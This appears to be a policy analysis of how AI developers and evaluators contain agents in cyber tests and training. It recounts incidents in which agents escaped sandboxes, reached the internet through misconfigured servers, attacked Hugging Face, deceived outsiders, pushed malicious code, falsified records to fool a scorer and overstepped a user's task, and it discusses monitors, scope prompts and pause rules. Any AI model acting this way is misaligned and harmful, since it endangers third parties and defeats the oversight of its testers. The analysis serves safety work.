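AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. The most direct check is to run a known solution in the same environment the agent will use. SandboxEscapeBench did this for its 18 scenarios.

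In two of Anthropic's incidents, the target was available at the start of the run but later became unreachable, which a check before the run could not detect. To handle such failures, the harness would have to keep testing whether the target still responds, and the agent would need a working way to give up.

A strict version of the rule would also exclude some of the most useful tests. For example, nobody could have shown beforehand that AISI's Zero Energy range was solvable. To learn whether a model can do something no human has managed, evaluators have to accept that the task may be impossible. They could reserve their strictest containment for such tests and tell the agent that giving up is acceptable.

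Cutting off the internet can make a task impossible. The spreadsheet task that led an agent to probe OpenAI's package store on May 8 referred to documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it was offline. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. A tester who moves an old evaluation into a sealed sandbox therefore has to copy in every document, package and web page that the tasks depend on. Otherwise, the missing material will give more agents a reason to attack the sandbox.

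According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI now runs all reinforcement learning for its frontier models in an offline environment made up of web content that it indexed and stored beforehand. Models can practise searching and browsing there without contacting an outside service. Some tasks will presumably still need pages missing from the stored copy, so testers would also have to check the tasks against it.

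### When a test may use the internet

AISI used to give agents in its cyber ranges internet access by default, although it already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It now requires a positive reason for granting access, so whoever wants the connection has to explain what the agent needs that the tester could not supply in advance.

Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may require an internet connection. For tests of its pre-release models, it will work with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run if the model goes out of scope. This condition is sensible but difficult to meet, because halting a run after the model has sent a harmful message does not protect the recipient.

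Simulation can sometimes remove the need for either a connection or a realistic network. When AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, it used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the results of the agent's commands, so no action reached a real system. This works well for studying what a model tries to do, but it would be a poor way to measure hacking skill, because an attack that works in simulation may fail on a real computer. GPT-6 Astra also usually recognised that the results were simulated.

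### Telling the agent what is off limits

The prompt in AISI's July evaluation named some systems as out of scope but did not tell agents to avoid deceiving people. A list of forbidden things will usually miss something. Listing what is allowed and ruling out everything else is safer, and in AISI's later simulations, a single sentence to that effect prevented most of the attacks.

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state what is in and out of scope, covering the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Listing only the targets would leave the permitted actions unclear. If a tester allows an agent to use GitHub because it needs to download a tool, the agent might reasonably conclude that GitHub is in scope, open an account there and start writing to other users. A prompt that permits only downloading would be much harder to interpret that way.

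Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone accidentally leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies even though the claim would be false. An instruction also gives a monitor a definite rule to check the agent's actions against.

Prompts are less dependable than barriers, but a clear prompt takes almost no effort to write and makes the results easier to interpret. If an agent attacks a third party after being explicitly told not to, the tester doesn't have to wonder whether the agent misunderstood the task.

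### New rules for outside testers

The three incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in an environment built by another company, where internet access was open by mistake. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices, which Anthropic also follows internally. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. They do not cover customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

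Anthropic says cyber evaluations should be treated as a special case because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

Anthropic's practices include a sealed sandbox, a statement of scope and live monitoring. Anthropic also asks partners to attack their own sandbox before they begin an evaluation. The model under test first examines the configuration for weaknesses without running anything. The partner then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. During the attempt, people supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

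Using the model under test as the attacker makes sense because it may be the strongest model available and is the one the sandbox has to hold. But the exercise depends on the model reporting what it finds. If it found a way out and didn't report it, the tester would wrongly believe the sandbox was secure, so the tester has to check the transcript and the outer sandbox as well as the model's answer.

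Anthropic also wants somebody to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, but does not say in its post who should do it. The original mistake was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular on this point, and a rule that names no one could fail in the same way. The partner seems the natural choice. Anthropic describes the practices as commitments and does not mention any inspection of partners' environments. A simple improvement would be to require the partner to send the result of the check, and to withhold access to the model until it arrives.

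Anthropic plans to refine the rules with its partners and extend them beyond evaluations. In August it was preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI's pause in early July lasted only about two days. The later pauses mostly lasted longer, and each organisation set conditions for ending them.

| Organisation | What stopped | How long | What had to be in place | Still off when last described |
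|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | *ExploitGym*, and all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | No fixed end | Limits on the environment, network and prompt, with monitoring and review, for each workload | *ExploitGym* and the research model |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal runs of its most advanced models | 11 days | Offline training environments, repairs and stronger monitoring | Live internet access in frontier reinforcement learning |
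| Anthropic, evaluations | Cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Briefly for internal tests; outside tests had resumed by August 31 | A blocking monitor and stronger isolation internally; the new rules for outside testers | None named |
| Anthropic, training | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | A monitor adapted for training | Some environments awaiting manual review or an updated monitor |
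| AISI | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | About two months | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests | Some evaluation work |

In July, OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the research model to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart, whereas in early July repairing a store had been enough for the whole programme to resume.

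OpenAI's pause in September followed a new failure. On September 20, a research model working on a search task got through a misconfigured DNS server (which translates website names into network addresses) and questioned an outside chatbot. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI acknowledged failures in both its network restrictions and its automatic shutoff for runs.

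The harm appears to have been slight, but the delay is worrying. OpenAI's August targets allowed about an hour between detecting serious misbehaviour and pausing it. This response came two months after the July incident and, if those targets applied, took more than twice the time allowed. It was still faster than on July 19, when staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

OpenAI restarted on October 1. It says its red-teaming beforehand found no simple route to the internet that its monitoring would miss, which leaves open the possibility of a complicated one. Radar Digital adds that OpenAI expects future models may find unknown flaws. The company has therefore made continuous security testing one of the criteria for authorising new training.

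AISI continued to study new models during its pause. It published its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra on September 28 and announced on October 1 that it could resume most evaluation activity.

Three US agencies have since recommended verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume their activity. This is one of ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating capable agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the agencies also advise testers to search their environments for anything an agent could use to keep its access or to communicate without permission. OpenAI's agents had left the means to do both in the package store.

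### Who can stop a test, and who can restart it

OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. The company is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. It intends to define severity levels, the behaviours that staff must escalate at each level, and the response that follows. The behaviours to escalate include getting around another company's security controls.

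The procedure will also set out who can make the main decisions, including pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying the people affected and approving a restart. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds that determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next one. Most of these measures were not yet in place in August.

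OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security from outside management. Both bodies existed before the incident, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board in early July. Senior overseers can't act on warnings that don't reach them, so the escalation triggers may matter more than the committees.

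The US agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This seems right for restarts, because there is usually time to consider them and the people under pressure to finish the evaluation should not decide alone. But requiring an executive's approval to stop a run would be a mistake, because agents can do a great deal while staff try to reach an executive. OpenAI's August procedure avoids this delay by letting the staff who are paged end an experiment themselves.

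The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. But Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this work because there is too much data for people to read. To follow the advice without reading every transcript, a company could add controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as network blocks, and have people review the most serious alerts.

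Britain is taking a similar voluntary approach. In September the Prime Minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. On October 12, AISI set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and said it would develop them with companies and other governments. It hopes that agreed best practice could later inform formal technical standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Evaluators can therefore still largely decide how strictly to contain a test, and developers can ignore advice they disagree with.

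### What counts as an incident, and who hears about it

OpenAI's staff struggled to recognise the early warnings partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories. NIST, NSA and CISA offer a definition of a control incident that would help. In such an incident, an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so compromises the policies or controls that define its task or keep it under human oversight. The policies can be implicit.

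Under this definition, an incident does not require an escape or a victim. OpenAI's message board and the forbidden internet access in May would probably have qualified, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. So would AISI's case, although no prompt had forbidden the agent to invent false identities. Deciding what is "significant" still requires judgement, and a busy company could use the word to exclude minor events that later turn out to matter.

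The agencies recommend coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. OpenAI and AISI already did some of this in 2026. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package-store software, about the flaw its agents had used. AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before describing it publicly, and worked with the company to notify the users the model had contacted.

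OpenAI's public announcement also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which uncovered other incidents. A private report to a regulator would not have had that effect unless the regulator had passed the warning on.

### Outside investigators

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked the key findings of OpenAI's investigation and helped identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI used their assessment in its own analysis, and METR and Redwood also published a separate account.

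The right to publish separately proved valuable. Wijk and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and readers would not have learned this from a single company report.

The investigation was limited, however, because the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and worked from transcripts the company supplied. Under these conditions, outsiders can check a company's interpretation of its records much better than whether the records are complete.

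Johnson reports that critics argue OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood, for investigations. The critics ask why the companies don't use more established cybersecurity or incident-response firms.

OpenAI's use of CrowdStrike answers part of this criticism. A security firm is well placed to reconstruct how an intruder moved through a network, but explaining why hundreds of agents joined an attack requires studying their reasoning, which is closer to METR's and Redwood's usual research. The criticism is stronger about how few such organisations there are. METR also tests frontier models, which requires the developers' cooperation, and this could make it harder for METR to criticise them, even if nobody applies pressure.

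METR is also due to examine the other two main cases. In August, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR of its own July incidents and the behaviour of Mythos 5 at AISI, and METR agreed to investigate. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, although the two had not settled the scope when AISI published its account. METR's experience of one case should help it with the next, but any blind spot in its methods could affect all three investigations. The US agencies recommend that developers work with independent external auditors to assess their controls and monitoring, which would bring in other reviewers before and after an incident.

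## What does strict containment cost, and what can it not do?

Cutting a test off from the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. AISI wants its new network controls to preserve the realism that its cyber ranges need. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risks of a connection. Neither organisation's account of its incidents includes a figure for how much internet access adds to a model's score, so testers have to weigh the known danger of a connection without a measure of what they lose by removing it.

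### How much an offline test may miss

A tester can supply in advance most of the tools and documentation that an agent would get from the internet in a hacking test, but recent news is harder to supply. On July 19, OpenAI's agents broke out of the package store's container with a recently published kernel flaw, which an older copy of the web might not have mentioned. An agent can also use the internet to contact people, as Mythos 5 did when it pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. Human attackers deceive people too, so an offline test leaves out part of a real attack, but a tester cannot ethically test that part on strangers.

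Internet access can also inflate a score if the agent looks up a published solution. Some of any gap between online and offline results could therefore come from cheating, and testers would have to read the transcripts to find out how much.

To measure the effect of a connection directly, a tester would run the same model on the same range with and without one. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% would require nearly 400 runs in each condition, while a difference between 50% and 80% would require about 40. AISI's whole July evaluation had only 122 runs across seven models. Half the runs in the experiment would also need the kind of open connection that led to the incident. Comparing an empty sandbox with one that holds a large local copy of the web would be safer, but it would measure the value of tools and documents,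 not live contact.

The lack of an internet connection matters mostly when a model fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability. For example, no extra access could have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on AISI's Zero Energy range. A failure offline is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or only a file it could have downloaded. A developer can allow for this by treating a near miss offline as a pass when deciding which safeguards a model needs. This will sometimes lead to unnecessary safeguards, but that seems better than another attack on a stranger.

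### Realism without an open connection

Evaluators can build more realism into the test network itself. Ghanem described AISI ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now uses in training, lets an agent search and read without contacting anyone. Controlled access to approved sites keeps the information current but is riskier, because a site that offers downloads may also accept messages.

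Realism of this kind can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-task benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million.

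One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would be cheaper for the tester, but only because the owners of the probed systems would bear the risk.

### When containment changes the behaviour under test

Containment can distort both tests of ability and tests of willingness, but in different ways.

An artificial setting does little harm to an ability test as long as the model still tries. But the model may hold back because it suspects a test or doubts that it has permission, as GPT-5.2 often did in SandboxEscapeBench. Testers can check the transcripts for this and repeat the run with clearer authorisation. Stating the scope explicitly should barely affect the score if the intended solution is within scope. If the score falls anyway, the model may have been earning some of its points by going out of scope.

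The result of a willingness test depends heavily on the setting and the instructions. If the prompt forbids contact with outsiders, the test measures whether the model obeys, and cannot show whether it would have left outsiders alone without being told. In AISI's simulations, adding one sentence about scope prevented most attacks, so a tester who always includes such a sentence will see better behaviour than a user who never thinks to add it. Testers who want to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use should run the test both with and without the sentence.

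Testers can also mistake obedience for misalignment. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* considers a test in which models appear to scheme but may only be following instructions, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Concluding from it that models are likely to scheme in real use would overstate the evidence, and could draw money and research away from other threats. AISI's simulations had a mild version of this problem, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply from the harness as permission.

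| Measure | Likely effect on a test of ability | Likely effect on a test of willingness |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | The score may be too low, though the agent also can't look up answers | The agent has fewer chances to misbehave towards outsiders |
| Explicit statement of scope | Little, if the intended solution is in scope | The test measures obedience to the statement |
| Simulated command results | An attack may succeed only in the simulation | The agent may behave differently because it thinks nothing is real |
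| Monitor that ends the run | A false alarm may cut off a run that would have succeeded | The tester sees the attempt, but not how far the agent would have gone |

Strict containment can also hide behaviour that testers need to know about. AISI said its incident was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. If AISI had blocked the connection, the agent could not have written to anyone. This is a poor reason to leave connections open, because the people it wrote to had not agreed to take part, and AISI learned more about the causes from simulated replays than from the original run.

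### What evaluators have to pay

None of the three organisations has published what it spent on its new containment. AISI assigned several teams to the work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and took about two months to complete the first phase. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Those moves give an idea of what a large company can spare, but they were part of the wider security effort that began in April, so they don't show what a secure test environment costs.

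Much of the cost is fixed, because a team that tests one model needs much the same network barriers and shutdown procedure as a team that tests ten. The burden is therefore heaviest for small evaluators. Free software such as Inspect saves them some of the engineering, but they still have to configure it, try to break it and monitor the runs. Several small evaluators could share a secure facility, but a mistake there would affect them all, as Irregular's mistake affected more than one developer.

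Containment also takes time that outside testers may not have. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Anthropic wants its partners to test their sandboxes at length, using the model they are about to evaluate. A partner that spends two of its five days of access on the sandbox loses 40% of its evaluation time. Partners could reduce the loss by doing most of the sandbox testing beforehand with an older model and repeating only the last part with the new one.

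Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Containment rules add another condition for access that the developer controls. The rules are reasonable, but a small, critical evaluator may be unable to meet them when a large contractor can, which could leave fewer independent testers.

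Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reports that some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. If developers agreed, outside testers would need secure environments for longer and have to test more versions of each model.

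### A failure of engineering or of alignment?

Anthropic's account of its incidents changed within about a month. On July 30, the company called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it had seen no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. On August 31, it still described an operational failure but added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning about whether the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models.

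AISI had disclosed its own incident between those two dates. The internet connection in that incident was intentional, so a wrong network setting could not explain what Mythos 5 did.

People who see the incidents mainly as engineering failures can point out that good engineering works whatever the model's motives. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing. Staff can also check a network rule directly, with more confidence than anyone can yet check a model's motives. In December, AISI wrote that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

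An open connection explains how the agents could attack real targets, but not why they did. Anthropic considers its own new controls critical for catching dangerous actions, but says they don't address what caused those actions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that evaluations will keep having some broken tasks and some barriers with holes, so a model's alignment has to hold up despite them. OpenAI's September failure supports this argument, because a misconfigured server let an agent out only two months after the Hugging Face attack.

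OpenAI plans to work on both problems. Besides building new sandboxes, it is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and stay within their permissions during long tasks. Mowshowitz considers much of this worthwhile but thinks OpenAI is treating a deep problem as a routine one. OpenAI attributed the July attack to a rare combination of events. Mowshowitz replies that the events were connected, because developers deliberately make models persistent and persistent models look for ways around impossible tasks. Training against each kind of misbehaviour separately may leave the underlying habit in place, or teach the model to misbehave only when it expects not to be caught.

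OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different, and says its priority is to find general methods. Its routine measures have also had some effect. Its monitoring detected the September failure quickly, whereas in July OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face. No one has shown that a deeper remedy works reliably. Mowshowitz has more hope for Anthropic's approach, which relies more on giving a model good character than on ruling out particular acts. Yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-scope actions at AISI. Anthropic's later models did much better in AISI's simulations, though they also suspected more often that they were being tested.

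Anthropic's experience in February suggests that developers can sometimes remove an unwanted behavior by fixing the training that causes it. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other tasks had mentioned one. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. By spring, however, it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents but does not believe they were the only cause.

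Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, considers it a major warning. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent altering its tests or reading an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and some tried to falsify their records. Cotra argues that after another increase of that size, agents might try to run a hidden operation inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. In August she expected them to be able to do this within about six months. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so the next group could be harder to notice.

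This prediction extrapolates from very few cases, and an agent that could run such an operation might not try to. Nearly all the agents the investigators studied focused on how their own tasks would be scored, a much narrower aim than control of a company. OpenAI also had several chances to stop them with ordinary measures. But the attack still grew large despite the agents' narrow aim. Developers have a reason to prepare for agents that hide from staff, even if they don't accept Cotra's timetable.

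Chan doubts that containment can keep up, because it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder. Some barriers work however clever the agent is. For example, it cannot send traffic through a network card that its machine doesn't have. But a useful test needs some channel to the outside to deliver the agent's commands and return the results, and OpenAI's own red-teaming agents have escaped from hardened virtual machines. Containment therefore seems more likely to delay the problem than to solve it. Still, for a test that starts next week, a tester can install and check containment but not alignment. Alignment matters more over a model's whole life, because a released model does most of its work outside any test.

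### What containment leaves untouched

A tester's sandbox does not restrain a model after its release. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's guidance for testers, explicitly excludes production environments, where agents do real work. As of early August, AISI had seen no clear indication outside testing of behaviour like that in its incident. Later that month, Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relayed media reports of a minor case in Australia. A user had asked an AI agent to book an early-morning gym class, and the agent reportedly hacked the gym's system and removed another person's reservation, which the user had not intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared such behaviour to a genie granting a wish in an unexpected way.

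Developers can add filters and monitors to models they run themselves, but they lose that control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a model with the hacking skills that a company now tests behind several barriers could be available for anyone to download within a year.

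Containment also cannot prevent all harm done through access that an agent needs for its work. An agent that answers email must be able to send messages, and it can use the same permission to send a dishonest one. The user can grant narrower permissions, or require approval before the agent does anything that is hard to undo. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, and some access is essential to the task. Blocking the Australian agent's access to the gym's booking system would also have stopped it from booking the class.
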